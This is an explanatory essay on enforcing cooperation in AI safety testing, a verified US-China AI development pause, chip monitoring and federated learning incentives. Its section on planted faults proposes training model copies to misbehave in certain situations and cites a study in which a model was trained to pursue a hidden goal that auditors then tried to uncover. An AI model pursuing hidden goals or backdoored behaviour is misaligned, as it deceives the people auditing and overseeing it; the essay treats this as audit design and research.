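The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download that model, so each tester could confirm that it had the same one as the others. Testers who use a model through an API cannot confirm this, because the operator can change the model between tests. Even with a downloadable model, the institutes cannot know what changes a company makes before using it in a product.

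How the members divide the work affects what they can check. In the language exercise, local testers judged whether a model's answers were safe in languages such as Kiswahili and Korean. A Japanese institute would struggle to check a Kenyan colleague's judgement of an answer in Kiswahili, so poor work is easiest to miss in the most specialised contributions. In the exercise, safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and automatic graders did not always agree with human reviewers.

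For the July 2025 exercise, the institutes divided the work into one strand on leaks and fraud and another on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that three members ran the agent tests in the cybersecurity strand. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, because the results depend heavily on choices such as which tools an agent has and how long it may try. Two careful institutes can therefore disagree about the same agent. Before a coalition could treat disagreement as a sign of shirking, its members would have to agree on these choices.

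The United States helped lead the first exercise, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it among the participants for July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it for the language exercise. The United States may have chosen not to take part, which would break no promise, but the other participants would still have to do without its expertise and money.

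The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names don't make the tests any worse, but they may reflect a change in what governments want from testing. If a coalition depends on voluntary work, such a change will affect it before any member formally leaves.

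### Why an idle tester is hard to spot

A tester can show others any fault it finds, but it could report finding none without doing any work. If faults are rare, that report will usually be right, so testers have less reason to check systems the more reliable those systems are. Researchers who study blockchains, networks in which computers check one another's calculations, call this the verifier's dilemma.

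Suppose testing a model properly costs South 100, and only 2 percent of the models it receives have a serious fault. South can report "no faults" without testing and be right 98 percent of the time. Even if every fault it misses is later discovered and costs it 1,000, South saves 100 per model and expects to lose only 20.

Having rivals test each other is a partial safeguard against lax testing, because each may want to expose the other's faults. But when they test each other repeatedly, the concern for future rounds that can keep them honest can also sustain a tacit agreement not to look too closely. If one publishes a harsh report, the other can retaliate in the next round. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other in a way that keeps out competitors without making AI much safer.

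### Planted faults

The coalition can make idleness riskier by planting faults that it already knows about. For example, someone could train a copy of a model to misbehave in certain situations and give it to South among its ordinary assignments. Suppose 5 percent of assignments contain a planted fault, which an idle tester always misses and a working tester always finds. If South pays a penalty F for each miss, idleness costs it an average of 0.05F per assignment and saves it 100, so F must be at least 2,000 to deter idleness.

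Even careful testers miss some faults. If a tester that does the work misses one planted fault in five, doing the work lowers its chance of a penalty by only 4 percentage points, and the penalty F has to rise to 2,500. An honest tester then pays an average of 25 per assignment in penalties, so the coalition has to pay it at least 125 to make the job worth taking. The coalition must also be able to collect the penalty. If South has deposited only 500, the coalition must plant faults in 20 percent of assignments to deter it from skipping the work, even if testers that do the work never miss a planted fault.

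Planted faults could deter the petty shirking that the four developers could not stop in the earlier example. Suppose South skips two assignments, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a planted fault. Its chance of being caught rises from 1 to almost 10 percent, and the ratio of gain to detection probability falls from 50 to about 5, well below the limit of 36.

The planted faults must be about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose a quick scan costs 30 and catches 90 percent of planted faults but few subtle real ones. By running only the scan, South saves 70 and faces an expected penalty of 10 at F = 2,000. Testers' access also affects what they can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the team with only API access did not.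 A coalition that gives its testers the same limited access could punish them for missing faults they had little chance of finding.

The method fails completely if South colludes with whoever plants the faults. If North plants them and tells South where they are, South can find every one without doing any other work. Testers can also tell one another where the faults are if the coalition reuses an altered model. An outsider with no stake in the results should therefore plant the faults and change them often.

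### Duplicate testing and peer prediction

Another option is to give the same assignment to two testers. If East does the test and finds a fault that South did not report, the coalition has reason to suspect that South skipped the test. If 2 percent of models have real faults and East always does its tests, the penalty for each fault South misses must be at least 5,000 to deter it from skipping tests. The coalition also has to pay for every test twice. If it duplicates only 5 percent of assignments, the penalty must be at least 100,000.

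No penalty will deter a tester from idling if East is idle too, because both will report "no faults" and agree without needing to communicate. Duplicate testing works better if each tester has to submit detailed results, since two idle testers would have to invent the same details. Comparing results is easiest when the right answer is an exact number, as when one computer repeats another's training work. With safety tests, two honest testers may get different results. Dishonest testers can also share a single set of genuine results and save half the work.

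Peer prediction pays testers based on whether their reports agree, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Paying for agreement alone would reward testers for always writing "no faults". A better version pays a bonus B when two testers agree about the same model and deducts B when their reports on two different models agree. Testers who always write "no faults" then earn no net bonus.

Suppose both testers work, always recognise a fault, and 2 percent of models have one. Their reports on the same model always agree, and their reports on two different models agree 96.08 percent of the time. Each tester earns 0.0392B on average, so B has to be about 2,550 to cover the cost of a test. If planted faults raise the share of faulty models to 7 percent, the required B falls to about 770 because the testers' reports vary more.

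But two testers can earn more by colluding than by testing honestly. Suppose they agree to report a fault in every odd-numbered assignment and none in the others. Their reports always match for the same model and match half the time for different models, so each earns 0.5B, almost 13 times as much as an honest tester, without running any tests. The coalition can stop this scheme by requiring a reproducible example of every fault. The testers could still agree to report the same genuine but trivial weaknesses in some models and skip the difficult work.

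| Method | Payment needed when a test costs 100 | Collusion that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in 5% of assignments | Penalty of 2,000 per miss | The planter tells the tester where they are |
| Testing every model twice | Penalty of 5,000 per miss, if the other tester works | Both testers report no faults |
| Peer prediction | Bonus of about 2,550 | Both testers follow the same arbitrary rule |

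Planted faults look like the best starting point for checking AI model testers because the planter knows the right answer, so two testers who do no work can't hide it by giving matching reports. Duplicate testing could then cover faults that nobody knows how to plant. Peer prediction is probably most useful for questions where honest answers vary a lot, such as how severe a known weakness is.

### When one failed test stops everyone

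*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a bad test result affects every participating developer, not only the tester or the model's developer. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development and notifies the others, which pause related work. The developers resume only after they have studied the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, set by a joint agreement, run through a shared auditor, or required by law.

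The scheme clearly appeals to a developer that finds a fault in its own model, since its rivals won't overtake it while it deals with the problem. It is less clear whether the scheme encourages everyone else to report faults.

Suppose a pause costs each of the four developers 10 in delayed sales. If North pauses alone, it also loses 15 worth of business, and each of the other three gains 5. If nobody reports the fault, each developer can expect to lose H from a resulting accident. Reporting then pays under these conditions:

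| Who pauses after a failed test | North reports a fault in its own model if | South reports a fault in North's model if |
|---|---|---|
| Only North | H is at least 25 | Always, because it gains 5 and avoids H |
| All four | H is at least 10 | H is at least 10 |

So coordinated pausing makes developers more willing to report faults in their own models and less willing to report faults in their rivals'. With H at 15, North would hide the fault if it had to pause alone but report it if everybody had to pause. With H at 5, South would report the fault if only North had to pause, but neither developer would report it if everybody had to pause.

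The developers then share an interest in staying silent, because together they would lose 40 from a joint pause but only 20 from the accident. Even if the public would lose another 1,000 in the accident, the scheme has given a rival that would otherwise have reason to speak up a reason to keep quiet. Each developer would also be tempted to rely on the others to search for faults.

A developer that has fallen behind might have the opposite incentive, to report doubtful faults in the leader's model. If its own model is too weak to have the dangerous capability, it may have little related work to pause. The coalition should therefore confirm a fault before everyone stops, although each day spent confirming a real one prolongs the danger.

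An independent tester avoids some of these problems because it loses no sales during a pause, though it may worry about losing its clients. The coalition can also punish concealment. If H is 5, hiding a fault saves North 5, and an extra penalty of 20 removes that gain if the others have a 25 percent chance of finding out later. But a developer that never looked for the fault has concealed nothing, so the coalition must also require particular tests and check that someone ran them.

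Planted faults can help deter testers from concealing faults as well as from skipping the work. If 5 percent of assignments contain planted faults and 2 percent contain real ones, about five in seven of the faults that South finds in another developer's model are planted. If South can't tell which are planted, staying silent about a fault carries a five-in-seven chance of the penalty for missing one, and only a two-in-seven chance of avoiding a pause. When South reports a planted fault, whoever planted it can identify the false alarm before anybody has to stop.

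## A verified pause between two states

Companies that share safety tests can survive some cheating, because a skipped test rarely decides which company gets ahead. But if two states pause AI development and one secretly restarts, the other may find out too late to catch up. Such a pause is central to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends to the United States and China but does not predict.

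In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how they could pause without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks whether two states would voluntarily join such an agreement and keep to it.

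### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both accept

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. Each decides whether to pause or to keep developing, and both have the same payoffs:

| | The other state pauses | The other state develops |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This state develops | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Surviving is worth 1 to a state, and strategic control over what follows is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both states pause, 20 percent if one develops and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both states make the same choice, each expects half the control, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both develop. If only one develops, it gets all the control and a payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

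Without monitoring, each state gets a higher payoff by developing, whether or not the other pauses, although both prefer a mutual pause (2.5 each) to mutual development (1.0 each). Monitoring helps if it exposes a secret advance within the response window, while the honest state can still restart development and recover its position. The threat to restart is credible because the honest state gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. If it restarts, the cheating state also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

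Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a state were cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance that the cheat gets through the window unnoticed is e^(−mw). A state therefore complies if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

which means that m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough, or one every 31 months on average. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then only 32 percent. This deters because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, but a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

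Both states will also accept monitoring only if they lose no more from it than they gain from the pause. In the example, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause gives each state 1.5 more than a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The lowest m that deters cheating equals this limit when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring that deters cheating reduces each state's payoff by more than the pause adds.

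Under these limits, neither state could be highly confident of catching a secret advance in time. To keep the chance that one succeeds to 10 percent over a 12-month window, negotiators would need 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each state 5.2. Even if both states spent their whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 51 percent of the time. Gan assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A government that cares more about the worst case might reject a treaty with these odds.

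However good the monitoring is, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as it did for Fudenberg and Koh's two firms at intermediate hazards.

The payoffs are illustrative, and *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a state that cheats successfully gains complete control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. If a secret advance gave the cheating state three quarters of the control, its payoff would be 2.4 instead of 3.2. That is less than the 2.5 from complying, so neither state would want to cheat even without monitoring.

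### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in the example is six months behind the leader, but it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less to copy and depends more on its own, slower research.

During the pause, both states keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research could run twice as fast after a year. A state that starts cheating in the second year therefore needs less time to catch up than one that starts on the first day, even though the visible gap between the two states hasn't changed.

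| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window falls to the critical 6.89 months. A treaty that promised to detect any breach within a year would fail even earlier. If the follower began cheating at month 12, inspectors could detect it ten months later and still meet that standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they did.

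The end date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The honest state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
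| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. The game stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the scheduled restart comes before a state that cheats could catch up. So with cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't fail at that month.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulations of a 36-month pause, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the payoffs raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and cooperating stays worthwhile with more monitoring. The benefit lasts only while both states comply, so inspectors must check the safety work as well as the pause.

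More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it doesn't depend on copying. If the two are equally capable, whichever cheats is ahead as soon as it starts, and the agreement works only if a short lead isn't decisive. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of control in a race, the follower gains less from pausing, and cooperation ends at month 10.8.

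The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast for any real treaty. The scenario that supplies Gan's development speeds assumes much higher risks, and with those risks a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation ends at month 10.4.

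In the model, being overtaken at the frozen frontier also counts as a decisive loss. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, even if it waits the full 36 months. The clock therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack.

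### What changes if cheats have few chips

Gan assumes a cheating state can use its whole national programme. Under Plan A, it would have only the chips that auditors had missed. If those are 1.5 percent of its compute, its own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed, the square root of that share. Gan's equations give an initial window of about 24 months instead of 12. If the hidden stock grew as fast as compute does in the example, the window would shrink to the critical length around month 55. If auditors sent every new chip to an inspected site, the hidden stock would stop growing and so would not shorten the window.

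This calculation goes beyond the cases in the paper, and it assumes that monitoring a few hidden chips is no harder than monitoring a national programme. But it suggests that inspectors can help most by limiting the compute available for cheating.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than 24 months partly because gaining a decisive advantage is harder than matching a frozen frontier. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

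Better algorithms could undo this protection by letting a small stock of chips do what once took a large one. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter asks what would keep the deal stable once both governments knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since each could then run it in secret. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the chips that accumulate in audited sites are also a danger, because they would make the next race faster if the agreement collapsed.

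### Counting chips and visiting sites

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives four reasons to start with compute: frontier AI needs it, others can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Each state would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could compare the declaration with the records of the few companies that design such chips and the few factories that make them. If the factories had delivered a million chips to a state that declared 970,000, the state would have to explain the other 30,000.

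This comparison detects missing chips but doesn't show whether someone hid them or threw them away. It also fails if a factory falsifies its records or makes chips in secret. Governments already restrict some chip sales, but Plan A would let two rivals audit the supply together.

Inspectors can visit a declared site and count its chips. Scher and Thiergart note that visits could begin immediately if the host state grants access. A visit shows that the chips are present, but not what they have been computing or whether they will still be there next week.

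Chips could also confirm their own location between visits. A nearby server would send a chip a message and time how long it takes to receive a reply signed with the chip's secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device can then answer from the declared site while the real chip runs elsewhere.

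None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. Large ones use a lot of electricity, which could help expose them, but Scher and Thiergart think covert sites may be hard to detect. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for such sites, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes.

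### Checking what the chips computed

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early plan for checking training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough records to show how training produced it. Inspectors would check the snapshots against the records and monitor the chip supply to catch anyone who avoided the system.

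Later designs put more of the monitoring in the cables between machines, which avoids changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) surveys several of them, including network taps and limits on how much data machines can exchange. A tap records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. The operator immediately commits to a digital fingerprint of each record, so it cannot rewrite the record later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating random samples of these records on machines with no outside connection.

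Sampling works well against large violations. If inspectors rerun 1 percent of the records and a violation requires 1,000 false ones, the chance that all of them escape is less than 1 in 20,000. If it requires only ten, the chance that all ten escape is about 90 percent. Inspectors must also be able to recognise forbidden work, because an honest record of a forbidden training run can still match when they rerun it. A tap also misses any traffic on cables it doesn't cover.

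Limits on communication are simpler because nobody has to read the records. Chips that train a model together exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send short texts. If each group of machines were limited to sending 10 megabytes a second, an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. A cheater could still use training methods that exchange updates rarely, such as those used by open networks that train models on volunteers' computers.

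Most of the parts for these systems exist, but no pair of rival states has a complete system it could rely on. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year of preparation, governments could securely remove the fast connections between machines or limit their capacity. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's full monitoring system would take one to two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before the two countries need them.

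### Guarantees built into the chips

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a claim about a chip's behaviour that the hardware can prove or enforce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much compute a training run used, or let auditors evaluate a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which a separate guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. This processor could, for example, add up the operations of many chips working on the same model.

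The guarantees fail if a state can open the enclosure undetected, alter the chips at the factory, or hide a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution is for each bloc to build its own guarantee processor, and for the chip to lock if the two processors disagree. Each bloc can then trust the result without trusting the other's processor, but both still have to trust the enclosure.

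Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to examine about one finished device in every thousand. If someone has altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. That is enough to deter a secret training run, which needs many chips. But a thief may need only one altered device to extract a finished model, and the inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

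Commercial chips already contain some of the necessary security features, but their makers usually design these to resist attackers much weaker than a rival state. No internationally trusted version exists yet, and one wouldn't cover the chips that states already own, which inspectors would have to track in other ways.

### When transparency itself is a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten security. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle also learns where it is, how well it is defended and perhaps how its owner trains models. In a crisis, the inspector's state could use this information to attack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United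 States and China, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information.

Gan's model leaves out this danger because its monitoring cost covers only resources. The omission could matter more than the price of the equipment. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that Plan A's verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, whereas monitoring consumes more than half the gain from cooperation in Gan's example. Adding the cost of security could bring real monitoring up to the level in that example. At the start of the pause, the agreement works only if monitoring costs at most 47 per unit, so if resources cost 27, a security cost above 20 would stop it from starting.

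Engineers have tried to answer the objection by designing ways to prove compliance without revealing anything else to inspectors. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research could reduce both the costs and the security concerns. In one scheme they describe, verification hardware with a single narrow purpose would send its records to a data centre that both states have verified. The centre would run the checks and reveal only the results.

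*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further, arguing that the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. It requires that monitoring not make the monitored site less secure. It doesn't require perfect detection, only that an undetected violation be either very unlikely or too small to matter. This fits Gan's result that a moderate chance of detection can deter violations, provided that the ones inspectors miss are small.

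These replies are convincing for a declared data centre, where the inspector mostly needs a yes-or-no answer, but they help much less with undeclared ones. To show that it has no hidden chips, a state might have to open military bases, which would reveal far more than a record of network traffic. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Coe and Vaynman's objection is therefore probably strongest for the search for the missing 1.5 percent, where Plan A is most uncertain.

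Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for open research under Plan A, so that everyone could learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. But published methods also help a party that cheats. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which methods spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so openness would shorten it.

### How large a lead a defector gets

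Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement that would cover all important AI chips. In a verification-based agreement, chips produce proof of what they have done, and the states decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block any computation that breaks the agreed rules. They conclude that such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

If the chips only report how they are used, a state that wants to break the agreement can use all of them at once. Its lead is the time the others need to notice, decide to respond and restart their own development. If the chips enforce the rules, the defector first has to break the locks or build new chips, and the others may notice before it has trained anything. Enforcement therefore gives the defector a smaller lead, as long as the honest states can unlock their own chips in time.

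That last condition is easy to get wrong. If changing the rules needs every member's consent, the defector can veto the release of its rivals' chips. But if a state can release its own chips without the others' consent, it can use that power to cheat. A two-month delay in unlocking the chips would have the same effect as the two-month restart delay in Gan's example, where cooperation ended at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The members have to agree in advance what evidence will release the honest members' chips and who will judge it.

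Chips that enforce rules also create a new security risk. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in another bloc's guarantee processor to restrict that bloc's chips in unexpected ways. A state might accept a larger risk of a defector gaining a lead rather than install a device that could disable its whole AI industry.

### A third state

Plan A begins with two states, but it would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did. Astral Codex Ten describes the additional countries as something like observers with little real say. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth these produce. These benefits can be withheld from a country that breaks the rules, unlike the lower risk of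 catastrophe.

A capable state that stays out limits how long the others can pause. If it resembles Gan's follower, which is six months behind and learns mostly from the leaders, it would catch the two paused states in 12 months, however well they monitored each other. Denying it enough chips to slow its own research by a quarter would delay that by only about six weeks. Halving the flow of methods to it would delay that by almost three months, but would require giving up the open research that some supporters of the plan want.

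Adding a third state as an equal makes cheating harder to deter. If each state then expects a third of the control instead of half, and Gan's other numbers stay the same, cooperation is worth 1.9, racing is worth 0.6 and a successful secret advance is still worth 3.2. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 50 percent. Restarting after a breach is also worth no more than waiting, so the threat to restart is barely credible. It fails if a race among three is more dangerous than a race between two.

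A state that makes chips or chipmaking machines may have no AI programme that threatens the others, so its membership barely changes what they expect from a race. But outside the agreement, it could supply uncounted chips to a member that cheats. The founding members therefore have good reason to offer it generous terms, and it has good reason to hold out for more.

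## Organisations that train one model together

In federated learning, organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This suits hospitals, for example, because privacy rules may stop them from pooling patients' records. When the model is a small statistical one, mathematicians can often calculate exactly what an organisation would gain by leaving, which nobody can do for two states abandoning an AI pause. This case therefore has the most precise theorems on who stays in a coalition.

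*On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes one round of training:

1. A central server sends the current model to every member.
2. Each member trains that model further on its own data.
3. Each member sends back the resulting changes to the model's parameters, called an update.
4. The server combines the updates, often giving more weight to members with more data, and uses the result to improve the shared model.

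The members repeat these steps for many rounds. Because nobody sees anyone else's data, it is hard to check what each member has contributed.

### Why a large data holder may leave

Suppose three hospitals want to estimate how long their patients take to recover from an operation. A hospital with few patients gets a noisy estimate, and combining results reduces the noise. But recovery times may really differ between hospitals, so a shared estimate is biased towards the other hospitals' patients. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the expected squared error for each member of a coalition:

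error = μ/N + σ² × [S + (N − n)²] / N²

Here n is the member's number of samples, N is the coalition's total, and S is the sum of the squares of the other members' sample counts. The average variance of a single measurement is μ, and the variance of the true averages across members is σ². The first term is the noise, which falls as the coalition gathers more samples. The second is the bias, which depends on how much of the estimate comes from other members. A hospital on its own has no bias and an error of μ/n.

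In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, μ is 10 and σ² is 1. Call the hospitals Ash and Birch, with 5 samples each, and Cedar, with 25:

| Who trains together | Ash's error | Birch's error | Cedar's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Ash and Birch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Birch and Cedar | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Joining the other two would cut Cedar's noise from 0.40 to 0.29 but add a bias of 0.12, so Cedar does slightly better alone. It would like to train with just one of them, but Ash and Birch prefer each other. In the stable outcome, these two small hospitals train together and Cedar trains alone.

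The critical number of samples is μ/σ², which is 10 here. At that size, the noise in a hospital's own estimate equals the variance between hospitals. Donahue and Kleinberg proved in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) that full membership is core-stable if no member has more samples than this, whatever the mix of sizes. If every member has more, each does best training alone, and complete separation is the only core-stable outcome.

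If some members have fewer samples than the critical number and others have more, the coalition may split. Whenever one member would rather train alone, every larger member would too. The resulting split may not minimise the average error, weighted by sample numbers. With members of 1, 8 and 15 samples, that error is lowest if the two smallest work together. But the smallest gets a better estimate by joining the largest, which welcomes it, so the middle one ends up alone. This raises the error by less than half a percent. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that if no member wants to move to a group that would accept it, the total error is at most nine times the minimum.

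Cedar leaves because the others' work makes its estimate worse, whereas the developers in the treaty game leave to benefit from others' work without contributing. Withholding benefits from outsiders would therefore not bring Cedar back.

Cedar might stay if it didn't have to use the same model as everyone else. If each member can mix the shared model with its own in whatever proportion suits it best, no member gains by leaving on its own, though a group still might. In one example, three members have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. The three small members do slightly better without the large one, with an error of 0.278 instead of 0.280. If members can also choose how much weight to give each partner, everyone does best when all members stay, because a member can ignore any partner that doesn't help. The errors then fall to 0.269 for the small members and from 0.0333 to 0.0325 for the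 large one.

These results assume that everyone knows how much data each member has and that all samples are equally informative on average. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies members that know the quality of their own data but not one another's. Poor data make the shared model worse, so the member with the best data leaves. Average quality then falls, and the member with the next best data leaves too. If the organiser asks members how good their data are and believes them, the coalition shrinks to nobody or to the member with the worst data. Capitaine and colleagues show that payments can prevent this. Without payments, an organiser can make full membership an equilibrium with high probability by using probabilistic checks on what members declare.

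### Contributing as little as the others allow

A member that stays may still contribute less than it could. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies members that want to reach an accuracy target while collecting as little data as possible. In a stable equilibrium, every member reaches its target, and none could contribute less and still reach it.

Such an equilibrium can be very wasteful. Suppose a central hospital works with 100 clinics, and the hospital and each clinic need 1 unit of useful data. The hospital's data are a tenth as useful to a clinic as the clinic's own, and a clinic's data are a tenth as useful to the hospital as the hospital's own. If the hospital collects 10 units, it satisfies everyone. But it needs only 1 unit, so it cuts back. Each clinic then has to collect at least 0.9 units, which together are worth 9 units to the hospital, so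 the hospital stops collecting. In the only equilibrium, the clinics collect 100 units between them, ten times as much as necessary.

This example is based on one that Blum and colleagues use to prove that the waste can grow with the square root of the number of members. They also ran an experiment in which four members trained a model to recognise handwritten letters, each aiming for 70 percent accuracy. With ordinary averaging, a member that contributed only a quarter of its data still reached its target 94 percent of the time. With an algorithm that shifts work away from members that have already reached their targets, it did so 45 percent of the time.

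*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives a simpler example with two members, each of which rarely sees the kind of case the other sees constantly. If each supplies one sample, they will probably cover both kinds. If one supplies nothing, the other must keep collecting until it finds the rare kind, which takes about 50 samples on average when that kind makes up 2 percent of its cases. In this second arrangement, neither member can do better by changing only its own contribution. Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner assign the contributions and pay each member exactly what its data cost, which removes the reason to lie about what kind of data it has but requires someone to fund the payments.

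### Giving better models to bigger contributors

A coalition that has no money to pay its members can reward them with more accurate models. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) shows that if every member receives the same model regardless of what it contributes, the coalition collects only as much data as the member with the lowest data-collection costs would have collected alone.

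Suppose a model trained on m records has an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√m, and 10,000 records cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth to a hospital. A hospital on its own would collect 10,000 records and reach 93 percent accuracy. Four such hospitals that share all their records would still collect only 10,000 in total, because each further record would cost the hospital collecting it more than the added accuracy is worth to that hospital.

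Karimireddy and colleagues therefore give each member a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributes. A hospital that contributes up to 10,000 records gets a model only as accurate as one it could train on its own data. Each further record improves the hospital's model by an amount worth slightly more than the record costs, until the hospital qualifies for the full shared model. In the example, each hospital contributes about 23,500 records and the shared model reaches 94.3 percent accuracy. The threat of a worse model is enough to secure these contributions, so the coalition never has to hand one out.

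The scheme gives hospitals little reason to stay in the coalition. The additional 13,500 records cost each hospital about as much as the extra accuracy is worth, so it ends up no better off than it would be alone, and even a modest legal bill could make it leave. An organiser that cares about stability could ask for fewer records and let the members keep some of the gain from cooperation.

Withholding accuracy during federated learning is also hard, because members need the current model to train it. The server could send a shirker a degraded version, but the shirker's updates would then probably be less useful. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all records are equally valuable and that nobody submits fake ones.

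### Measuring what each member added

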